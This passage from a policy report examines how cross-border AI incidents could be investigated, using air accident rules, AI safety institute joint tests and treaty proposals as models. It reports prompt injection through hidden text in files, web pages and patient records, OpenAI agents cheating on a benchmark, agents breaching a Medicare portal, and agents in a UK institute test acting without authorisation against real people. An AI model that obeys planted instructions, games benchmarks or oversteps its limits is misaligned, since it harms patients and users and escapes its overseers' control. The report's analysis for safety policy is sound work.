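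The 58% comes from IATA slides published by ICAO, and the 63% from *Infographic* (2026) by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Both cover the same five years, so about ten more reports must have arrived between the two counts. Some of the missing reports are therefore late rather than abandoned, and "about half" was probably too pessimistic by November 2026. The 36% comes from a paper submitted to ICAO by ACVFFI (2025), a federation of victims' families. That figure also includes serious incidents, which may explain why it is so low.

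The low rate for fatal accidents is the most worrying figure in the table. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that countries usually say they lack enough qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because somebody may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also cites conflicts of interest, for example when the state runs the airline or air traffic control service under investigation. Money and training could solve the staffing problem, but they wouldn't help much when a government doesn't want an answer. In a working paper for ICAO (2025), IATA asked for support for countries that cannot afford their own investigation authority.

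### Air India flight 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. A year later, British, American and European agencies had not received a draft report from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), according to Chitra's *FPJ Exclusive*. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that in July the Indian government promised to give the Supreme Court the draft in a sealed cover in early October. On 18 November the government asked for another two to three weeks, according to Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash*.

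This delay does not in itself violate Annex 13. The 12-month target applies only when it can be met, and India published the required interim statement on the first anniversary.

A more serious complaint is that the investigation isn't independent. Petitioners at the Supreme Court, including the captain's father and a pilots' body, want a separate inquiry. Their side has alleged that three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator. If so, the regulator's own staff are helping to decide whether its oversight contributed to the crash. Annex 13's independence rule is meant to prevent this.

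The Foundation for Aviation Safety, a campaign group, has accused the AAIB of ignoring about 100 documents on electrical and computer faults in the aircraft (The New Indian Express' *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026)). Investigators must analyse relevant evidence, but they need not announce what they have received, so the AAIB's silence doesn't show that it ignored the documents. The bureau told the court that Indian law absolutely forbids it to give cockpit recordings to the public or an outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). Outsiders can't confirm or dismiss the criticism until the final report appears.

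### China Eastern flight MU5735

In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 plunged from 29,000 feet into a mountain in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. As of November 2026, China had not published a final report. It has reportedly cited national security, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from the United States. The NTSB had helped the Chinese investigators, and on 1 May 2026 it released its 2022 report on the flight recorder after a freedom of information request. The data shows both fuel switches moved to "cutoff" at the same moment while the aircraft was cruising, as Regan reported for CNN. Experts agree that somebody then put the aircraft into a dive and a full roll, but the recorder data cannot establish exactly what happened, according to the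 San Mateo Daily Journal.

American law generally keeps the NTSB's records of a foreign investigation closed until the lead country publishes its report or two years have passed, whichever comes first. The two-year limit gave the public some of the evidence when the lead country would not publish. Freedom of information laws would be less useful for AI incidents, because they apply to government records and most of the evidence would be on a company's servers.

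### What the 2026 amendment changes

ICAO's governing council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 23 November 2028. ICAO says it was responding to cases in which countries had ended safety investigations, or transferred them entirely to other organisations, after suspected "unlawful interference", a term that includes hijacking and sabotage.

- A new note makes clear that the lead country must complete the safety investigation even if it suspects an unlawful act.
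- Investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. The existing text refers to "available" material, which authorities could read as permission to hold some back.
- New guidance suggests what a country with a conflict of interest could do: delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or other countries to observe it, or release verified facts promptly. The guidance also stresses communication with victims and their families.
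- Countries must send ICAO final reports on aircraft above 2,250 kilograms. The limit had been 5,700 kilograms.

The details of the note, the word "available" and the weight limit come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which describes the draft before ICAO voted on it. The Commission expected a few updated definitions to apply earlier, from 26 November 2026.

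ICAO says the new standards "will ensure" that conflicts of interest do not halt or compromise investigations. This is optimistic, because the Commission describes the guidance on conflicts as voluntary, so the government with the conflict would decide whether to hand over the case. The clearer duty to finish an investigation is more useful than this guidance, because other countries can cite it when a government stops investigating.

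### Who could dissent from an AI report

Suppose Kenya's draft report attributes the methotrexate poisonings to the American company's model update. Under rules like Annex 13's, the United States, Singapore and any other country whose patients the agent had harmed could each attach a technical dissent. The companies could comment only through their governments.

In aviation, this arrangement filters out weak arguments because the NTSB can decline to repeat what Boeing tells it. The United States has no independent investigator for AI, so an American official might forward the developer's position under the government's name. It would be more honest to let the developer publish a reply under its own name, separate from any government's dissent.

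The Ethiopian case also suggests that if the lead country omits a dissent, the country that wrote it should be free to publish it on the same day as the report, without the details that would help attackers.

Investigators can replay an AI incident if the developer has kept the model, whereas nobody could repeat the Ethiopian flight to find out whether a bird had hit the sensor. A country that disputes the cause should therefore have to name a test that would support its view. For example, American officials who blamed the Singaporean firm's instructions could predict that the errors would disappear if the new model ran with the old instructions. The developer would then have to allow the test.

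### What to withhold from attackers

AI investigators would have to protect witnesses, as air accident investigators do, and also avoid publishing a working attack. If the poisonings began with hidden text in a patient's record, that text is the best evidence of the cause, but anyone who read it could paste it into another clinic's records.

Investigators could describe the attack without publishing its text. The public needs to know that hidden text redirected the agent, which versions were vulnerable, how often the attack worked and why no check stopped it. Investigators should withhold the exact wording, along with access keys, unrepaired flaws and workable ways to evade a developer's monitoring. They should name the company and report the warnings its managers overlooked, because these details don't help an attacker, even though they embarrass the company.

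The withheld material would be worth stealing. Thormodsson lists protecting accident records from cyberattacks among the issues facing ICAO's investigation section, and a collection of working attacks on AI systems would tempt attackers more than most accident files.

### Publication or confidential sharing

Airlines want investigators to publish their final reports. IATA's *Impact of Delayed or Missing Final Investigation Reports on Flight Safety* says these reports turn an investigation's findings into changes in training, operations, design and regulation. Publication also lets outside experts find mistakes in the analysis and puts pressure on a company or government that has ignored a recommendation.

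Confidential sharing also has advantages. A small group of developers and governments could discuss a flaw before anyone had repaired it, and companies would probably say more in private. But the members would tend to be large companies and rich governments. The Brazilian firm in the chlorine case, which adapted a French open-weight model for water treatment, would probably not be a member, and neither would the utility in Mozambique that used the adapted model. Nobody keeps a full list of the people who run a given open-weight model, so only a public warning has much chance of reaching them.

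Publishing is therefore the better default, except for details that would make another attack easier or expose victims. To protect those details, investigators could write two versions of the report. The table shows how they might divide the methotrexate findings between the two versions if hidden text had caused the errors.

| Subject | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | How hidden text changed the agent's behaviour | The exact text, and variants that also worked |
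| Systems | Companies, products, versions and dates | Details of systems that are still vulnerable |
| Harm | Number and type of injuries | Coded medical records |
| Tests | Methods and error rates | Test files and agent logs |
| Dissent | Each country's technical argument | Evidence that would reveal the attack |
| Response | Recommendations and replies | Weaknesses that remain after the fix |

METR's report on the Hugging Face breach has a public version and a fuller private one, and OpenAI decided what to remove from the public version. In an international investigation, the lead country should decide what to remove, after hearing the company's objections. Every participating country should see both the public and restricted versions and confirm that the public conclusions match the restricted evidence. Otherwise, a government could hide an inconvenient cause by including it only in the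 restricted version.

The restrictions should also expire. The NTSB's two-year limit is a possible model. Withheld material would become public after two years unless the lead country renewed the restriction and gave its reasons. Some material, such as medical records or instructions for making a weapon, should never be published.

### Getting a fix to everyone who needs it

Regulators can act without waiting for a final report. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the Ethiopian crash, which they could do because each country knew which aircraft were on its register.

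A developer can correct a model on its own servers even faster, and every customer using the current version gets the correction at once. Customers who chose to stay on an older version have to switch to get it. Other developers need a description of the failure and a test that shows whether their own models share it. In the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks in a benchmark had encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat, so every laboratory using that benchmark had reason to check its own agents.

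It helps to discuss a recommendation with its recipient before issuing it. An investigator in Nairobi may not know whether a developer can make a model read dosage abbreviations more reliably, or whether the deployer could add a separate dosage check more quickly. ICAO's *Amendments Adopted in 2019* lists a new note in Annex 13 about consultation on draft safety recommendations.

Open-weight models are the hardest to fix. In the chlorine case, the French developer could release corrected weights and put a warning on the download page, and the site that hosts the model could email everyone who had downloaded it there. But none of this would repair the Brazilian firm's adapted version. The firm would have to repeat its training on the corrected model, and the utility in Mozambique would then have to install the result. People who had got a copy elsewhere might never hear about the fault.

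Investigators should therefore also recommend protections that don't depend on the model. A mechanical limit on the chlorine pump would prevent an overdose whichever version was running. If attackers could exploit the flaw, withholding its details would only delay attacks, since some old copies would never be repaired. The lead country would have to give known users a reasonable period to act and then tell everyone else.

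### Checking a foreign developer's fix

A government that receives an air safety recommendation must reply within 90 days, but the danger may remain after it replies. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The surrounding airspace still had safety gaps 21 months later, including an unresolved conflict over route altitudes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). All the main authorities in that case were American, whereas Kenya would have to check the work of a company in another country.

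Officials could check much of the response to the methotrexate fault by testing the product itself. They would first run a set of test prescriptions on the old model, to make sure the test could detect the error, and then run the same set on the new one. They should include prescriptions the developer has never seen, because a company could correct the published examples without fixing the underlying fault.

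Suppose the agent used to make the error once in 1,000 prescriptions and the developer says the rate is now below one in 10,000. Officials would need about 30,000 tests without an error to support that claim with 95% confidence, ten times as many as investigators would need to reproduce the original error. A few hundred tests without an error would be almost no evidence for it. The developer would also have to confirm which version of the agent was tested, and officials would need to repeat the tests after major updates.

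Australia could not check OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach in this way, because the model was experimental and the improvements OpenAI promised are to its internal monitoring and speed of notification. A drill would be a better test. OpenAI could stage a harmless breach of a mock government portal without warning its monitoring team, while an outside observer timed how long the notice took to reach the Australian government. The drill would require OpenAI's consent, or a law that made such drills a condition of doing business in Australia.

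A country without that leverage can still keep a public list of its recommendations. The NTSB publishes the status of each of its own, including those that received a response it considers unacceptable. For AI, the list should separate fixes that outsiders have tested from those the developer only says it has made.

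## Coordinating investigations through AI safety institutes

Kenya, Singapore and the United States, which hold most of the evidence in the methotrexate case, already work together in an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has no mandate to investigate incidents, but the institutes' staff have tested AI models jointly, which gave them practice in some of the technical work of an investigation. Several proposals would have the institutes respond to incidents too.

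### The network and its tasks

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were still members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

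On 8 December 2025 the British institute announced a new name, without the word "safety", for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK also became the network's coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). At its launch the network had no secretariat. The British and American institutes did most of the work a secretariat would do (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

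The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its founding mission statement: research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The priorities do not include investigating incidents, and the network has since moved towards the science of measurement. In Seoul it completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

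Most individual institutes don't investigate either. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the members' planned functions and found that only the EU AI Office had a regulatory role. Australia's institute monitors and tests AI and advises officials, while regulators remain responsible for dealing with harm, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

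### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with independent runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One open-weight model and one closed | Agents working in nine languages |
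| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK, EU, Australia | Two open-source models | Agents attempting hacking tasks |

The first is the closest to an incident investigation, because the institutes had to explain why their results disagreed. All three gave the same model the same mathematics problems, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. They exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to differences in how the institutes' software extracted answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

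For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

The third test, which was the largest, covered agents. In some tasks, a file or web page contained hidden instructions to leak private data or send the user's money to a stranger. This kind of attack could have caused the methotrexate poisonings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one model behaved safely in about 46% of all tasks and the other in about 23%. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and helped check the results in Kiswahili.

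In the cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise, each of the three institutes varied different settings, and other members helped analyse the transcripts. Agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Incident investigators could also blame a model for a fault in their own equipment.

Pairs of institutes also work together outside these exercises. Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and found that an agent can complete a task correctly while mishandling data (Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*).

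### The Rapid Response Network

After the Grok images, Just Security published a proposal for a standing Rapid Response Network among the institutes. Members, including China, would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements, similar to nuclear hotlines, that oblige each to respond as far as its domestic law allows. Every signatory would have to provide some minimum response, so a country with weak AI laws could not ignore an alert.

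The proposal lists institutes in the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. It omits Kenya and Australia, the countries harmed in the methotrexate case and the Medicare breach. This may be an oversight, because the proposal also names the existing network as the natural place to set up the arrangement.

The 48 hours could start only when a member knew about an incident. Services Australia confirmed the Medicare flaw on 15 September 2026, so other members would have heard by 17 September, a week before the Australian public did. But OpenAI's email would have come just as late, unless the company had also been required to report the breach to an institute.

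The plan is attractive partly because it needs no new treaty body and could start within months. However, a binding written agreement between governments is a treaty under international law, whatever they call it, and some parliaments would want to approve it. Governments can act faster through a non-binding arrangement. Australia and the UK signed one on AI safety in May 2026, less than a month before the Medicare breach. It provides for sharing information about emerging risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

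### Earlier proposals for the network

Three groups made suggestions about cooperation in general before the network's first meeting in 2024. Incidents were only part of what they covered.

Adan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose that safety institutes first exchange information that is safe to share, such as what counts as an incident worth attention. A permanent working group could then monitor harms and safety incidents. Later, a central body could pass information between members through secure channels, as financial intelligence units do when they track money laundering. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies and other organisations could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent staff from the most developed institutes,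 probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating members.

CSIS was more cautious about how much a new network could do. It recommended a few specific projects, meetings about every six months and more influence for the members that contribute most. New members would have to show that they could contribute. That requirement makes sense for research but less for incidents, because the country with the injured patients may have the fewest AI specialists. IAPS's associate tier would suit such a country better, provided that associates could send and receive alerts.

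*Safer together*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2024, summarises The Future Society's report *Weaving a Safety Net*. According to the summary, institutes could agree in advance on how to share data, evaluate a system jointly and communicate in a crisis, and some could specialise in incident response. The summary also compares three kinds of secretariat: one that rotates among countries, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. For incident response, a rotating secretariat looks like the worst choice, because its staff would keep changing and contacts could go out of date. An international organisation would be more neutral, but its procedures could be slow.

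### Proposals since the 2026 agent incidents

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an incident-reporting pilot on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on incident categories and which details to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. Like Altman, Wong cited aviation as the model.

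Wong's pilot would be broader than the Rapid Response Network because it would include near misses and reports from businesses and governments that use AI, so it could reveal failures that the developer had missed. But it would be weaker because participation would be voluntary. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that countries had accepted the pilot (EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026)).

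Companies have also made proposals. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that in August OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to discuss how to run dangerous tests safely. These discussions could prevent incidents, but they are not a plan for investigating them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes international cooperation that includes preparing for severe cross-border incidents, and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

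### How a joint inquiry would run

These proposals are mostly about exchanging information, and an inquiry needs more than that. The methotrexate case shows what the institutes might do.

Kenya's institute would first send a preliminary alert, with a few anonymised examples of the wrong prescriptions, to every other institute's 24-hour contact point. The American and Singaporean institutes would immediately ask the developer and the deployer to preserve the model, the agent's instructions and the logs. The EU AI Office could put the Kenyans in touch with the authorities in Finland, where the servers are.

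Kenyan safety investigators would lead, and the institutes would test the model for them. France's air accident agency did similar work when it read the flight recorders for Ethiopia. Investigators also have to find out why no clinic noticed the daily doses, and experts in testing models are not especially qualified to answer that.

Next, the institutes would try to reproduce the error on the exact version of the model that the clinics had used. The developer would be unlikely to send copies of its weights to several countries, but it could run a frozen copy on its own servers and let each institute send test prescriptions to it. To check that nobody changed the model during the tests, an inspector at the company could take a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after the tests and compare the two.

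The institutes should first run the same set of ordinary prescriptions and check that their results match. Singapore's mathematics score was off by 6.3 percentage points because of its software. If an agent makes an error once in 1,000 prescriptions, a discrepancy that large would be 63 times the 0.1% error rate the institutes are trying to detect.

When investigating incidents, the institutes would also have to depart from their usual approach to evaluation. France's institute recommends starting with light tests to see whether there is anything to pursue, which saves money. But 300 test prescriptions would have only about a 26% chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, and a clean result could end the inquiry too early.

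Institutes sharing the work would do better to each test all four combinations: the old and new models, each with the old and new instructions. If Singapore tested only the old instructions and the United States only the new ones, a difference between their laboratories could look like an effect of the instructions. Three institutes could each run 1,000 prescriptions per combination, or 12,000 tests in total. Each combination would then get the 3,000 tests needed for a good chance of seeing the error, though comparing error rates accurately would take more.

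A simple program can count the prescriptions in which "weekly" became "daily", but people should read the transcripts that might explain why. In the third joint test, the two AI models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

Finally, the institutes would write a joint technical note covering the versions they tested, their methods, their results and any disagreements. Kenya's investigators would use it in their own report. The note could leave out dangerous details, as the Canadian institute recommends for evaluations.

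| Step | Closest rehearsal | What the joint tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and contact points | None, because members planned the tests in advance | Responding at short notice |
| Preserving evidence | None | Persuading a company to keep a particular version |
| Reproducing the fault | The first test, and the reruns by Japan and Australia | A rare fault in a company's private system |
| Dividing the tests | The third test | Working for investigators outside the network |
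| Joint technical note | The reports on all three tests | Naming the product responsible |

The last gap could be politically difficult to close. In the second and third tests, the institutes did not reveal which model produced which results. A note on the poisonings would have to name the product so that other clinics could tell whether they were using it.

### What the institutes can offer

The institutes' main advantage is that they already have people who can investigate AI incidents. A new investigation body would have to recruit the same scarce specialists. GovAI also notes that government evaluators were among those who revealed the recent agent incidents.

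AI safety institutes have very unequal resources. Australia has given its institute A$29.4 million over four years, while the UK allocated about A$460 million to its own in the 2025 spending review, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Singapore's institute has around A$11 million a year. Even the British figure is small next to the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. A network would let poorer institutes use the equipment and staff of richer ones.

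Some institutes also know the developers well. The British and American institutes have agreements with several companies to test models before release. CFG's 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, reports that some companies said they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This anecdotal evidence suggests that companies may cooperate with competent officials who cannot force them to. After an incident, a company's engineers would already know whom to call, and the institute would know which records to ask for.

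### Access without legal powers

A company that cooperates with tests before release may be less helpful after its product has injured people. Adan and colleagues point out that the network cannot make companies comply. In their view, companies share information with the American and British governments partly because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from them. Kenya has no such influence. By September 2026 leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but access alone may not be enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI chose most of the early transcripts.

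Companies may also refuse to share secrets with ten governments. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models because a leak from one member could help rivals copy dangerous capabilities. CSIS adds that the law may prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information about models.

The institute that already has an agreement with the developer could solve part of this problem by acting as host. It would run tests that the other institutes designed and send them the outputs, but not the model. The others would have to trust the host, although they could check its code and logs, as the institutes did in the first joint test.

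This still would not help if the developer refused to cooperate. Only legislation in the developer's country, or in a market it depends on, could compel it to. Mandatory testing of the kind Microsoft supports would be a useful start if the law also let the institute test a model again after an incident and keep the version it had tested.

### Institutes with different duties

The members' different mandates create another problem. The EU AI Office can seek fines, so a developer might not want to speak candidly to a group that includes it. CFG observed that the Office's two roles could make it harder to build trust with companies. Leaving the Office out would be a poor solution, because it is the only member with strong legal powers over developers.

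Like the Office, Australia's institute is a member with links to enforcement, since it advises regulators on whether AI companies are complying with Australian law. Any agreement to protect witnesses' statements would have to cover these links too. Institutes that could not legally accept the agreement could help with the tests but stay out of the interviews.

### American policy and China's absence

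*Safer together* warned in 2024 that institutes should not rely too heavily on one another, because a political change could end their cooperation. The American government has since renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given it a more commercial role, according to Failure First, a website critical of the change. The American institute led the first joint test with the British and Singaporean ones, but did not take part in the second or third.

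The United States was still a member of the network in July 2026, however, and the network's new guidance builds on a NIST document. Other institutes could do most of the technical work without the American institute, since they have already run two exercises without it, but they could not replace it as the body closest to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The network could reduce the risk by preparing two institutes for every task and by asking the American one to commit to a narrow duty, such as passing on alerts and requests to preserve evidence.

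China is a harder case because it has never been a member of the network. If a Chinese model caused an incident abroad, the network would have no established contact in China to ask for evidence.

Adan and colleagues suggest admitting China as an associate member, or admitting particular organisations as observers. They mention Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside a ministry. A Just Security article proposes including the China AI Development and Safety Network. A limited agreement to share incident alerts would be easier to accept than full membership, because an alert can describe a failure without explaining how to build the model. China would also want to receive alerts about American models, which gives it a reason to send its own.

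### When an institute investigates its own work

If an institute tested the faulty model before its release, it would have a conflict of interest in the investigation, because investigators would have to ask why its tests missed the fault. Annex 13's independence rule is meant to prevent the same conflict in aviation.

In July 2026 the British institute caused an incident itself. While testing how well several models could solve a hacking challenge, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

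The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems, contained the incident within about an hour and published a technical report a week later. This was much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia, and the institute deserves credit for its openness. But it had designed the test and run the agents itself, which made it both the operator and the investigator, in aviation terms.

A sensible rule would bar an institute from leading the technical work on an incident if it had tested the model before release or had run the agent. The institute would hand over its earlier results as evidence, and another member would design the new tests and write the note. This rule would often exclude the best candidates, because the institutes with the most access to unreleased models are also among the most experienced. Excluded institutes could still lend computers and staff, as long as the staff worked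 under the lead institute's direction and the note disclosed the earlier tests.

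## Creating an international agency or treaty

Safety institutes depend on companies' goodwill, and a treaty could replace some of it with legal duties. Governments that joined would have to help foreign investigators, and they might also create an agency to coordinate the work. Politicians, researchers and executives proposed many such bodies and agreements in 2026, but most of the proposals focused on preventing harm and included little about what would happen after an incident.

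The table shows which powers each proposal names. It also includes two existing treaties, on AI and on chemical weapons.

| Proposal or treaty | Receive notices | Send experts | Demand access | Publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency like the IAEA | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Researchers' letter, October 2026 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Incident records, eventually |
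| Guterres's UN framework | Favours openness about incidents, but names no recipient | To evaluate advanced models | Not specified | Not specified |
| Manchester Compact | Developers would tell governments and the public | To check how developers manage risk | Not specified | Not specified |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Countries exchange information | No | No | No |
| US-China incident reports | Yes, within 48 hours | No, but a joint group would review reports | No | No |
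| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limits | Yes |

### An agency like the IAEA

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA, the UN's nuclear organisation, to coordinate on AI. He wanted it to be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances, but did not say what it could do after an incident.

The comparison to the IAEA is ambiguous because the agency does two different jobs. Under agreements that countries have signed, its inspectors regularly visit nuclear sites to check that those countries are not diverting material into weapons. After an accident, it receives notices and can send experts, but only to a country that wants them. Japan, for example, accepted an IAEA team in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster.

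An AI agency modelled on the accident work would add little in the methotrexate case. Kenya would probably welcome its experts, but has only the patients and their prescriptions. To examine the model, the experts would also need an invitation from the United States. An agency modelled on the weapons inspections might already have staff at the developer's offices, but they would be looking for forbidden activity, so a treaty would have to give them the separate task of explaining accidents.

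Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor at the University of Queensland. He would draw on the IAEA and ICAO to get stronger safety standards, mandatory outside audits and more transparency. He lists incident analysis among ICAO's functions, but ICAO studies data from many accidents and leaves individual investigations to countries. An AI body that copied ICAO might notice that one model was failing in both Kenya and Peru but be unable to find out why.

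Other proposed treaties would control which models companies may build. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Under the paper's own proposed treaty, a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models above such a threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances until development could proceed safely.

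Auditors with this much access could be very useful to investigators. But a computing limit would be a poor way to decide which incidents to investigate, because even a small model can poison people if it misreads prescriptions.

### The researchers' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containment (keeping AI models inside their test environments) and maintain a registry of security incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Two years earlier, another group of scientists prioritized national authorities that would respond to incidents and wanted an international body only in the long term (Fortune, 2024).

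Reuters describes the registry as a record of significant incidents, whereas Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, writes that developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure. Nichols's version would probably produce far more reports. In both accounts, the records would eventually become public.

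Neither account mentions a power to send investigators, obtain a company's logs or punish a company that fails to report. The body would also miss many incidents that need international investigation. It would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but not incidents in which no AI system escaped, such as an agent misreading "weekly" as "daily" or Grok producing sexualised images.

The scientists' immediate advice in the letter is that developers should disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet during tests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). This might have prevented both breaches, which would have been better than investigating them afterward.

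Reuters also reports two sceptical views. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the act may not cover unreleased prototypes, and it gives countries outside the EU no role in an investigation. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential threat. He may be right, but engineering failures are a large part of what air accident investigators look for.

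Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models. The board is so far only his suggestion, but Nichols notes that it would include ways to report incidents.

### Guterres's framework and the Paris Call

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

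Guterres wanted countries to develop the framework within a year. He also said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help them learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, as the makers of aviation and nuclear energy technology had been (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

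None of this is a proposal for UN investigators. Independent oversight could come to include a right to examine incidents, but it could equally mean an annual review of companies' safety plans. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers of AI services to have the right, as a condition of the sale, to cut off the services in an emergency. A small country might get this power without a treaty. A buyer could also require the developer to keep its logs and admit investigators after an incident. Those terms would have helped the Kenyan clinics, but not Australia in June, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal came from an experiment rather than a product Australia had bought. A single clinic would have little bargaining power, so governments would do better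 to negotiate these terms together.

Two weeks before the Barbados summit, France published the Paris Call for AI safety and security. President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that participants in the Paris talks supported faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Macron has suggested making acceptance of its principles a condition of access to markets. That would give companies a stronger reason to comply, but the principles would need much more detail before officials could enforce them.

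### The Manchester Compact

The UK will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", and that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks.

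Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Embedded experts could reach evidence much sooner than outsiders such as METR, and might have noticed the Medicare breach before the company did. But Burnham described their job as checking how a company manages risk. He did not say they could investigate an incident or tell the affected country what they had found.

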